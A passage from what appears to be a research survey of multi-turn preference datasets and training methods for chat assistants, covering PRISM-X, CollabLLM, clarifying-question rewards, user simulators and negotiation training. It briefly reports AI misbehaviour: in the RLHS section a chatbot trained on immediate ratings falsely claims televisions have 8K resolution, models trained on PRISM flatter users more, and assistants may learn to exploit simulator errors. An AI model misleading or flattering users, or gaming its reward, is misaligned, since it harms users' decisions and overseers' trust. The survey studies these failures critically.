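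Later replies resemble each other closely, which may make them less useful for training than their number suggests. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how far similar candidates limit what a model can learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o pick the reply that better expressed a given set of values, such as traditional or secular ones, and trained Llama models on the choices. When the candidates were sampled independently, whether from one model or from 21, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. When one model wrote four deliberately different replies together, win rates rose to roughly 70–90%. GPT-4o also graded the results, but it played both roles in every condition, so bias in its judgments can't easily explain the gap.

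PRISM's later turns use independent samples from one model, the same arrangement that failed in that test. If both samples answer immediately, for example, choosing between them can't teach a model to ask a clarifying question.

### Releases that label whole conversations

A few newer datasets do have conversation-level labels. InterMT, by Chen and colleagues, has both turn-level and conversation-level labels. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) released two more datasets with *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*. P²-MTD contains about 11,000 pairs of Chinese dialogues, each pair starting from the same user query. Five LLM judges chose the better dialogue overall and on ten separate qualities. The dataset is big enough to train a small evaluator, but it contains no human judgments. Daily-MTD is meant for testing. Ten computer science students talked to chatbots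 for two to ten turns, and five researchers rated 600 of the resulting dialogues.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the best of the newer designs in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back two years later. Each participant sent one opening message to four models, then talked to all four in separate panels for at least two minutes and about five turns, and could write different messages to each. All four models stayed in the comparison, even after a weak first reply. At the end, participants ranked and rated their own four conversations. The release has 8,473 conversations.

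*PRISM-X* also shows that training on turn-level preferences, mostly about first replies, can make whole conversations better in users' eyes. One of the four models was a small Llama trained with DPO on the pooled PRISM data. Participants rated whole conversations with it 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than conversations with the same Llama before this training. Much of the gain came from longer replies, though. The two models trained on PRISM also flattered and agreed with users more, which participants rewarded, and conversation-level labels don't protect against longer replies or flattery being rewarded in this way.

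The four models ranked in the same order after the first reply as after the whole conversation. All four were versions of Llama, so this is weak evidence about models that differ in how they handle a long exchange. The labels were also noisy. A participant's ratings and ranking, given minutes apart, agreed on the best conversation only 69% of the time.

| Dataset | Size | Turns | Who wrote the user's messages | What raters judged | Label for a whole conversation |
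|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 comparisons | Varies | Paid crowdworkers | Two replies to the same history | None |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | About 161,000 messages | Varies | Volunteers | Alternative replies to one message | None |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 32,980 comparisons | Up to 3 | Visitors to a free website | Two models answering the same messages | A vote may cover several turns |
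| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 messages with rated replies | 3.4 on average | Paid participants | Up to four models, then two samples of one | Free text only |
| Skywork-80K (2024) | About 80,000 pairs | Mostly 1 | Mixed sources | Two replies | None |
| Arena 140K (2025) | 135,634 votes | Varies | Visitors to a free website | Two models, with a new pair after each vote | None for the full session |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 comparisons | 2–4 | Paid annotators, many with a ready-made opening | Four replies from one model | None |
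| P²-MTD (2025) | About 11,000 pairs | Several | An existing Chinese collection | Two dialogues | Choices by five LLM judges |
| Daily-MTD (2025) | 600 dialogues | 2–10 | Ten students | Finished dialogues | Ratings by five researchers |
| PRISM-X (2026) | 8,473 conversations | About 5 | Returning PRISM participants | Four parallel conversations | Rankings and ratings by the user |

### One path out of sixteen

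Suppose an assistant offers two candidate replies at each of four turns, and the annotator always continues from the one they prefer. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible paths, and the annotator follows only one. The number would be larger if it included the different messages the user might write.

In a four-turn conversation with two candidate replies per turn, the annotator reads eight replies, but the four rejected ones have no continuation. The dataset therefore contains only two complete conversations, the one the annotator followed and the same conversation with the rejected reply at the last turn. Pairs from such datasets differ only in the last turn, so a developer cannot use them to compare conversations that diverged at the first turn.

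The recorded histories are also unusually good, a drawback shared by the turn-by-turn BlenderBot comparisons. A deployed model that produces the better and the worse candidate equally often would give the better one at all of the first three turns in only one conversation out of eight, yet all the fourth-turn labels come from such histories. In the harmful half of HH-RLHF, the histories are unusually bad instead. The REFUEL experiments suggest that this kind of mismatch between recorded and deployed conversations modestly hurts performance.

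A larger dataset would not solve the problem, because the annotators who prefer one reply may differ from those who prefer the other. In the invented example of the ambiguous request, 70% of annotators preferred an immediate answer over a clarifying question. Out of 1,000 conversations, 700 would then show what happens after an answer and 300 what happens after a question. The 300 annotators who wanted to be asked may have had vaguer requests or more patience, so a difference in how the conversations ended could come from the annotators rather than the replies. Dataset makers could get a fair comparison by continuing a small share of conversations from a randomly chosen reply, whatever the annotator preferred.

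When human raters disagreed with the rankings that Wang and colleagues based on simulated endings, the raters had often called a tie. A tie in Arena data may likewise hide a difference that hadn't appeared yet.

Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment includes a rating of whether participants got what they wanted from the conversation. As with logs of deployed systems, a conversation that stops at the third turn may have succeeded or failed.

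### Who writes the user's messages

In most of these datasets, the user was either doing paid work or trying out a free service. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour and asked them to discuss their values and controversial topics. Community Alignment paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The researchers supplied the opening prompt in 69% of its conversations, and annotators wrote all the later user messages. An annotator who didn't choose the question may judge the answer more like an outside rater than like a user.

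PRISM gave every model a hidden instruction to keep its replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length would influence ratings less and participants would tire less. This limit excludes most of the material that long conversations usually depend on, such as drafts, code and detailed plans.

Suh and Chang measured how much the user's side of conversations differs between datasets. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, after hiding the assistant's replies and removing telltale marks such as privacy tags. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It was most accurate on HH-RLHF, identifying 86% of its conversations. Matching conversations from three of the datasets on topic, task, type of follow-up and length lowered accuracy by only three to six percentage points.

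This shows that the users write differently, but not that they prefer different replies. The original PRISM study by Kirk and colleagues offers some evidence on preferences. It ranked models by the same method on PRISM and Chatbot Arena data, and OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while small open models such as Zephyr-7B did better. The datasets differed in their topics, participants, incentives and permitted reply lengths, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. It does show that a reward model could learn to rank models differently depending on which dataset it was trained on.

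These differences also carry over into user simulators. Suh and Chang trained simulators on different datasets and gave them the same goals and the same assistant to talk to. A classifier could still identify each simulator's training dataset, and the measured gap between two assistants depended on which simulator was used. Developers who use simulated users to fill gaps in preference data may therefore reproduce the peculiarities of the data they started with.

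### What last-turn contrasts cost

*MUSIC* is the most direct attempt to measure what a reward model loses by learning from conversation pairs that differ only in the last turn. Li and colleagues added pairs that differ in many turns to the Skywork data and tested whether the resulting reward model chose better replies.

Each pair starts with a conversation from Skywork that has at most five turns and is cut off after a randomly chosen turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro then continues it twice, for up to five more turns each time, playing both the user and the assistant. In the preferred branch, the assistant answers the user. In the other, a hidden prompt tells the assistant to invent a request that is closely related to the user's but different, and to answer that one well. The invented request doesn't appear in the finished transcript.

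If the user asks for a vegetarian dinner for two, for example, the assistant in the worse branch might give an excellent menu for a large party. The simulated user reacts, and the assistant's next reply also fails to address the request. Every reply is fluent, but none quite answers the question. No human labels the pair, because the procedure determines which conversation is supposed to be worse.

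After removing conversations too long for the reward model, the team had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 synthetic ones. They trained one reward model on the original pairs and another on both sets, starting each from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

For the main test, Gemini played a user who opened with one of 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. At each of three turns, Gemma generated two, four or eight candidate replies and the reward model picked one, a method called best-of-N selection. Gemini then compared the finished conversations in pairs, reading each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first one. It consistently rated the conversations produced with the reward model trained on the extra data higher, and their lead generally grew with the number of candidates.

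Gemini 1.5 Pro thus simulated the users, wrote the synthetic training data and judged the results, so a reward model that had only learned Gemini's preferences would also have won. The *PRISM-X* experiment gives some idea of how serious this problem is. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same transcripts. Its overall scores for the four models were very close to the humans', but it picked the individual participant's favourite only 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. An LLM judge can therefore rank systems correctly and still produce poor training labels for individual conversations.

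A second check used RewardBench, a set of mostly single-turn pairs with known answers, so it did not depend on Gemini as a judge. With the extra data, overall accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. The biggest gain was in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%, while ordinary chat slipped from 91.9% to 91.6%. Li and colleagues had not expected the gain in reasoning, and suggest that coherent multi-turn dialogues may help a model assess reasoning steps.

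The second reward model had 31,000 more pairs than the first, all written by Gemini, a much stronger model than Gemma. The experiment can't rule out that this caused some or all of the improvement, regardless of which turns the pairs differed in. A fair control would add the same number of Gemini-written pairs with the fault only in the last reply.

The synthetic pairs don't force a reward model to read the whole conversation either. Every reply in the worse branch misses the request, including the last, so a model that used only the final exchange could still rank most pairs correctly. It could also learn to rely on whether simulated users repeat or correct themselves. In the best-of-N test, the candidates at each turn share the same history, so the reward model only has to compare the latest replies. The test shows that it makes those choices better, according to Gemini, but doesn't show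 whether it can compare conversations that diverged earlier. Pairs in which one early reply is wrong and all the later ones are good would be a harder test of that ability.

### Adding turns to open training data

Developers can also lengthen the conversations in their training data without changing what the labels compare. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tried this with Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. They note that open training recipes consist mainly of single-turn data, and that developers add longer conversations without much thought about their effect.

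Their benchmark gives a model the same question twice, once by itself and once after up to seven related questions and answers. The question makes sense without the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 picks the better reply. If earlier turns made no difference, the reply in the longer conversation would win 50% of the time. It won 38.9% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced the last two.

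Graf and colleagues built training conversations from single prompts written by real users. They had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related questions, then placed these before the original prompt as earlier turns. They also included conversations that a model had with itself. They needed no raters to create preference pairs, because a strong model wrote the preferred replies and a weak model wrote the rejected ones.

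Adding 10,000 such conversations to Olmo's preference data raised the score from 35.0% to 40.9%, and adding 20,000 raised it to 44.2%, with almost no effect on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Training on the conversations as examples to imitate, without preference pairs, raised the score from 30.1% to 41.9% but made the model worse at both knowledge and instruction-following.

The turns themselves may explain only part of this. As a control, the team cut the same 10,000 conversations to a single turn each and repeated the training.

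| Training data | Preference training | Imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| No added conversations | 35.0 | 30.1 |
| 10,000 conversations, cut to one turn | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| 10,000 conversations, up to eight turns | 40.9 | 41.9 |

The single-turn versions produced about two thirds of the gain in preference training and nearly nine tenths in imitation training. On this measure, most of the benefit of 10,000 multi-turn conversations came from having more chat data of that kind. In a second comparison, with single-turn replies by GPT-4, the extra turns mattered more for the model trained by imitation than in the first. Its win rate rose from 10.0% to 16.9% with the single-turn versions and to 20.7% with the full conversations.

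Both measures are static tests, which grade only a model's final reply to a conversation history written by a stronger model. They show whether earlier turns distract the model, but not how the conversation would have gone if it had written the earlier replies itself.

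## Training experiments that score a reply by simulated later turns

Most preference datasets don't show how the conversation would continue after each candidate reply. Researchers can generate those continuations with a user simulator and train on the results. Several teams have done this since 2024, and most report better assistants. But they measured most of the gains with simulated users, so those gains are meaningful only if the simulated users behave roughly like people.

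### How CollabLLM scores a reply

To score one reply, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation three times, for up to two more turns each time. The reply's multiturn-aware reward is the average score of the three conversations:

$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} R^{*}_i, \qquad R^{*} = S - \min(\lambda N,\, 1) + J$$

$S$ is the task score, which measures whether the final code passes its tests, whether the final maths answer is correct, or how closely the final document resembles the article the simulated user has in mind. $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $J$ is a grade from 0 to 1 from an LLM judge for how engaging and interactive the assistant was. For code and maths, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the penalty is half a point for 1,000 tokens and stops growing at 2,000.

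Suppose a user wants a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't mention punctuation, and the assistant asks what to do with it. Three invented continuations might go like this:

| What happens next | $S$ | Tokens | Penalty | $J$ | $R^{*}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers and the code passes | 1 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| The user answers vaguely, and the code passes after a correction | 1 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
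| The user answers, but the code fails | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The question's score is the average, 1.0. If the assistant had written the function immediately, and the three continuations had scored −0.3, 1.0 and −0.3, that reply's score would be 0.13. The question becomes the preferred reply in a preference pair, although it contains no code.

To build training data, Wu and colleagues have a model propose several replies at each turn, rank them by this reward, and pair a high-ranked reply with a low-ranked one. The conversation continues from the high-ranked reply, as in turn-by-turn datasets, but the low-ranked reply's score already includes an estimate of how the conversation would have gone after it. The team collected 500 conversations for each of the three tasks and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, partly by imitation and partly with DPO. They then trained two of the four versions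 further on new simulations of those versions' own replies.

### Results with simulated users

The table compares the original Llama, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM trained with DPO on fresh simulations. Interactivity is graded by an LLM judge and rescaled to be out of 100.

| Measure | Original | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
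| Code: problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the better baseline. The largest gain was 32% in maths, where CollabLLM solved 33 of 200 problems and the baseline solved 25. This difference of four percentage points has a standard error of about 3.5. In code, CollabLLM solved 12 more problems out of 600, which is also a difference of about one standard error. The improvement on all three tasks makes luck a less likely explanation. CollabLLM still failed more than 80% of the code and maths problems.

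Interactivity rose by much more, 46.3% on average. The maths figure in that average, 36.4%, is measured against the original model; against the instructed model, the gain is 30%. Since the reward included a grade for interactivity, the increase mainly confirms that the model learned to do what it was rewarded for.

The comparison has another weakness. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies in the prepared training data, so CollabLLM learned partly from a much stronger model, while the baselines did not.

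Another experiment by Wu and colleagues gives better evidence about the effect of simulating later turns. On the document task, they compared several rewards, including one with the same task score, token penalty and judge but no future turns. It did worse than the versions that simulated one, two or three future turns. Simulating more turns generally helped, and the team chose two to limit the cost.

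They also scored two replies to a real request like the one in the example above. One reply wrote code at once, and the other asked a clarifying question. An LLM judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, even though it removed punctuation and common words without being asked to. The task score alone was zero for both replies, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution yet. When the scoring included two or three simulated later turns, the question scored much higher.

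Training on the code task also made the model ask for clarification more often on questions about short stories. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original Llama, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then hired 201 crowdworkers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, assigned at random. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original Llama, and people spent 10.4% less time, or about three minutes, since conversations in the study averaged 28 minutes. With CollabLLM, 57% of people gave their document one of the top scores, compared with 39% for the original model.

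Ratings for the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's rose. However, participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, even if they were happy with an earlier draft. That rule may have favoured an assistant that keeps asking questions. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

Participants in the study liked the finished assistant. None of them used a model trained on the same data with an immediate reward, so the study doesn't show how much the simulated turns contributed to that result.

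### Changing what the score measures

Simulating later turns can't help if the final score measures the wrong thing. *CollabSciReM* kept CollabLLM's simulated turns but added grades for justification, logical flow and novelty, along with terms for clarity, completeness and format. It trained four Llama and Qwen models on 8,620 synthetic research conversations, once with this reward and once with CollabLLM's.

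An LLM judge from a different model family preferred the science reward for all four models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the science-trained version won 65.3% of comparisons. Length can't explain that result, because the two versions wrote replies of equal length. But the judge preferred three of the four original models to their science-trained versions, which won 33.5% to 45.5% of comparisons. The original models wrote replies 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, and these comparisons don't show whether the judge overvalued length or the training removed useful material.

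Results on tests with known answers were also mixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 22.6% to 30.0% with CollabLLM's reward and 31.7% with the science reward. On MINT, which measures success within five turns, the same model fell from 47.1% to 43.4% with CollabLLM's reward and 36.9% with the science reward. A Qwen model of similar size improved on MINT with both rewards.

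In a blind study, subject experts rated the science-trained Llama 0.56 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than a version trained only for accuracy and interactivity. The difference in logical justification wasn't statistically significant. None of these comparisons includes a model trained without simulated turns, so they measure the effect of changing what the score rewards but not the effect of simulating later turns.

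### Learning to ask questions

Clarifying questions are the clearest case for scoring a reply by later turns. In 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi tested their labelling scheme on short factual questions that annotators had answered differently. For each answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. A clarifying question's score is the share of these users who get the answer they want after replying to it. A direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies immediately. If the scores tie, the direct answer is preferred.

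If someone asks who won the last football World Cup, they could mean the men's or the women's tournament. A direct answer satisfies one of the two simulated users and scores 0.5. Asking which tournament they mean scores 1 if the model knows both winners. If it knows only one, asking also scores 0.5, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The label therefore depends on whether the model can use the user's reply.

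The team trained three small models to ask better questions, using the same candidate questions but different ways of ranking them. The results below are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answers and the answers the users wanted.

| Model | Before preference training | Ranked by a single-turn reward model | Ranked by the simulated next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
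| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The gains of four to six points over the single-turn reward model must come from the rankings, since the candidates were the same. But the rankings based on the next turn also used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so part of the gain may come from those answers.

Asking also helped with unambiguous questions. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these when it answered directly, and the best-trained version scored 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the meaning is clear.

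Hints from the simulated user could also explain the gain. GPT-4 played the user in the tests and knew the correct answer. The researchers counted a question as a failure if GPT-4's reply contained that answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating the answer. A real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't give such hints.

The team also trained a Llama 2 model to choose between asking a question and answering. It asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, while a version that asked just as often but at random scored 23.4. The labels were much more useful for teaching the model what to ask than when to ask.

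Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, had more success with timing. They took 4,930 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed the stated goal, or the goal and many of the details. A simulated user then supplied a missing item only when the model asked about it. Their reward for a question is

$$R_{\text{turn}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_1^{(k)} - \lambda L_k\big) + \alpha\,\min(|\Delta|,\,\delta_{\max})$$

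The average is over $K$ possible continuations of the conversation. $F_1^{(k)}$ measures how well the final answer would cover what the user wanted, and $\lambda L_k$ is a penalty for the number of turns. The last term gives immediate credit, up to a limit, for $\Delta$, the items this question revealed.

The team simulated all the continuations before training began. They treated conversations that had revealed the same items as the same situation, so they didn't have to simulate the rest of the conversation twice. For example, asking about budget and then screen size leads to the same situation as asking in the opposite order.

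Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question for only about 2% of the vague requests. After training, it asked one for 88% to 91% of them, but for only 5% of requests that were already complete. Dropping the simulated later turns from the reward lowered the coverage score from 0.64 to 0.58 for requests without a clear goal, and from 0.67 to 0.60 for those that also lacked details. Without those turns in the reward, the model's questions revealed nearly as many items per turn, but its final answers covered less of what the user wanted.

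Some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from better answers rather than better questions. On complete requests, coverage rose from 0.58 to 0.74 although the trained model hardly ever asked a question, so it had apparently also learned to address more of the user's stated needs. Zhang, Bao and colleagues say their gains are probably an upper bound, because their simulated user always cooperates, while real people may give partial answers or refuse to elaborate.

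### Letting the rater see the consequences

Some consequences appear only after the conversation is over. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that give advice. A pleasant conversation with such a chatbot can lead to a bad decision. A rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction. Training on these ratings rewards chatbots for making people too optimistic.

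The remedy is to simulate what happens next before asking for a rating. In the main experiment, a simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The customer buys one or none, finds out whether any purchase meets the requirement, and rates the service. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and supplied about 11,000 preference labels for each type of advice.

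Liang and colleagues used a utility score to measure how good the decision was. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

Training a chatbot on immediate ratings raised the simulated customers' satisfaction while their utility fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome told the customer that none of the options had 8K resolution.

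The team then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
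| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated a chatbot that misled them almost the same as one that didn't. A conversation-level label collected at the last message would not have captured the difference either.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when they are inaccurate. If the simulation of a product's performance ignores what the chatbot said about it, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. But customers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot could still avoid blame after talking someone out of a suitable purchase. Shopping is also easy to simulate, because a table of product features determines the outcome. For advice about a career or an illness, simulating the outcome would require far more guesswork. The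 people in this study also had no money or health at stake.

### Training against more realistic users

All of these methods assume that a model playing a user reacts enough like a person for what the assistant learns to carry over to real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026). They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, varying only the user simulator. LLM judges scored each finished conversation of up to five turns rather than individual replies, but the training depended on simulated users, as CollabLLM's did.

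The simplest version of the simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to act as a user. The second version began with a real user's first message, and the third also had a personality trait, such as impatience. For the fourth, the team fine-tuned the same model on user messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

The researchers then recruited 283 people for writing tasks like those in the CollabLLM study. In each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better reply, and continued the conversation from it.

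| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-play, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against simplest role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training an assistant against the simplest role-play simulator produced no detectable benefit for real users, although the judges used in training scored it higher. With that simulator as the user, its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the untrained assistant and 82.5 for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

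More realistic role-play did help on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the test's checklist items. Training raised this to 53.6% with the simplest role-play, 56.6% with real first messages, 57.7% with personalities as well, and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator. A larger role-play model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did, reaching 64.8% with 32 billion parameters. WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator both draw on WildChat, which may have given that simulator an advantage, but the study with people didn't use WildChat requests.

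The failure of simple role-play seems to contradict the CollabLLM study, in which people preferred an assistant trained with a prompted simulator, but the two experiments differed in many ways. CollabLLM started from a larger model, learned from GPT-4o's replies, and used a reward with a task score and a token penalty. Its participants each used one assistant and rated it, while those in the later study chose between replies at every turn and continued from the better one, which may hide benefits that build up over a conversation. The later result means that gains with a role-playing simulator aren't good evidence of gains with people, though it doesn't show that CollabLLM's gains weren't real.

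### Natural wording and realistic decisions

A simulator trained on real messages may still make unrealistic decisions. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with 3,866 real customer-service conversations, in which 51.2% of users left their contact details. When general-purpose models played those users, the share ranged from 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.7% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. The models matched the outcome of individual conversations only 50% to 59% of the time, little better than chance. Annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side identified the real one in more than 98% of cases.

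Fine-tuning on real conversations made the simulator sound much more human, and annotators' accuracy at telling it from a person fell to 61.8%, where guessing would give 50%. But it left contact details only 12% of the time. Chen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the simulator for matching the ending and the rise and fall of interest in real conversations. After this training, it left contact details 50.5% of the time and matched 79% of individual outcomes, and annotators could no longer tell it from a person.

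This complicates the case for the May study's fine-tuned simulator, which learned only to imitate users' messages. Training with it improved a writing assistant, but an assistant whose reward depends on users' decisions may need a simulator that also reproduces those decisions accurately. Chen and colleagues haven't yet trained an assistant with their simulator.

A simulator that makes unrealistic decisions can also leave a training method with little to learn from. Suppose each reply gets three continuations, and the reward is whether the user leaves contact details. A simulator that agrees 5.8% of the time will refuse in all three continuations for 84% of replies, so most replies will tie at zero. One that agrees 79.7% of the time will accept in all three for about half of replies. If it agreed as often as real users do, all three continuations would end the same way for only a quarter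 of replies.

### Cost, noise and outdated scores

Each simulated turn needs one message from the simulator and one from the assistant, so three continuations of two turns take 12 generated messages. A judge then grades the three conversations. Looking four turns ahead, the limit in CollabSciReM, would take 24 messages for the same number of continuations. Ordinary RLHF scores a reply with a single pass through a reward model.

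Three continuations give only a rough estimate. In the worked example, the scores of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3 average 1.0, with a standard error of 0.36. In the earlier example of replies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, three continuations of each favour the better reply in 44% of cases and the worse one in 25%, and the rest are ties. Excluding ties, this is about as accurate as a human rater who is right 63% of the time.

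Training can average out such errors over many pairs, as it can with noisy human labels. But the mean scores of chosen and rejected replies are a poor measure of how much real signal a dataset contains. In CollabLLM's document data, chosen replies averaged 0.31 and rejected ones 0.25. Noise alone could produce a gap of that size, because the procedure always chooses the higher-scoring reply.

The scores also depend on which model finishes the conversation. Lang and colleagues suspected this was one reason their teachers trained on continued lessons did poorly. GPT-4o finished the conversations in CollabLLM's prepared data, so a question could earn a high score because GPT-4o made better use of the answer than a small Llama model would.

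To address this, Wu and colleagues ran another round of DPO with fresh simulations, in which the current model continued its own conversations. The extra round raised the share of solved problems from 12.3% to 13.0% in code and from 15.5% to 16.5% in maths. These gains are small and could come from the extra training rather than the fresher scores. Zhang, Bao and colleagues' map of continuations removes the need for simulation during training, but its scores can't change as the model improves.

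The simulator can also become outdated. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant may learn to steer conversations into situations that were rare in the simulator's training data, where the simulator may react unrealistically and the assistant can learn to exploit its mistakes. They propose starting short simulations from many points in real conversations, which leaves fewer turns for errors to build up. With only one or two simulated turns, however, the assistant may never learn a strategy that takes longer to work. Retraining the simulator on people's conversations with the latest assistant would avoid that compromise, but it would bring back much of the data collection that simulation was meant to replace.

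## Training on task results in negotiation, customer support and tutoring

In many of the experiments above, an LLM judge supplied at least part of a conversation's score. An outcome reward, like the sale price in Car Dealer, can replace the judge with a formula. This score is exact, but a designer still has to decide what to count, how much to penalize failure, and whose result to measure.

All but one of the training experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model holds several conversations from the same starting point, and a program scores each one, so nobody has to label preference pairs. Training then makes the model's messages more likely if their conversation scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below. If the scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.4, so the model's messages in the first conversation become more likely,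 those in the last become less likely, and the middle two conversations have no effect.

### Haggling over one price

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over products from Amazon. The buyer has a secret budget $B$ and the seller a secret cost $C$. If they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

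$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

For one test product, a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, which left $32.76 to divide. Before training, the buyer offered $50 and then its whole budget of $56, which the seller accepted, so the reward was 0. After training, the buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and the seller accepted. The buyer paid $26 less than its budget, for a reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79.

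Walking away scores 0. An offer above the budget ends the conversation with a score of −1, as does a message in the wrong format. In some conversations the budget is lower than the seller's cost, so no price suits both sides. Any deal in these conversations scores −1, because the program stops the seller from going below its cost and the team set the lowest possible reward at −1.

The buyer was Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and an untrained copy of it played the seller. Liu and colleagues describe four phases over 60 training steps:

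- **Steps 0–12:** The buyer learned to open far below its budget.
- **Steps 12–20:** Its offers became so low that sellers kept walking away, and its reward stopped rising.
- **Steps 20–30:** It opened a little higher, and more negotiations ended in a deal.
- **Steps 30–60:** Its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still succeeded.

They attribute the last phase to persuasion, partly because conversations became longer. But where a deal was possible, conversations ended up shorter than they had been during the deadlock, so the extra length may come from cases where no deal was possible. In the cologne example, the final price was one the seller had named in reply to the first offer of $10, so the low opening offer seems to have affected the price more than any later argument did.

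The trained buyer did much better than larger models that had no training in this game.

| Buyer | Reward against the training seller | Reward against GPT-5.4 | Deals closed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 0.41 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.27 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning (671 billion parameters) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 93% |
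| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 0.34 | 0.11 | 91% |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4, but the second reward column is still informative because the trained buyer had not encountered the seller in that column before. The trained buyer's reward was about twice GPT-5.4's against both sellers, so it had learned more than the habits of its training partner. It also did better than GPT-5.4 against sellers told to be insulting or stubborn. It reached a deal with the stubborn seller in 40% of negotiations, compared with under 7% for GPT-5.4, though its average reward against that seller was only 0.12. All the sellers were language models, so these results don't show how the buyer would do against a person.

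### Contracts with several terms

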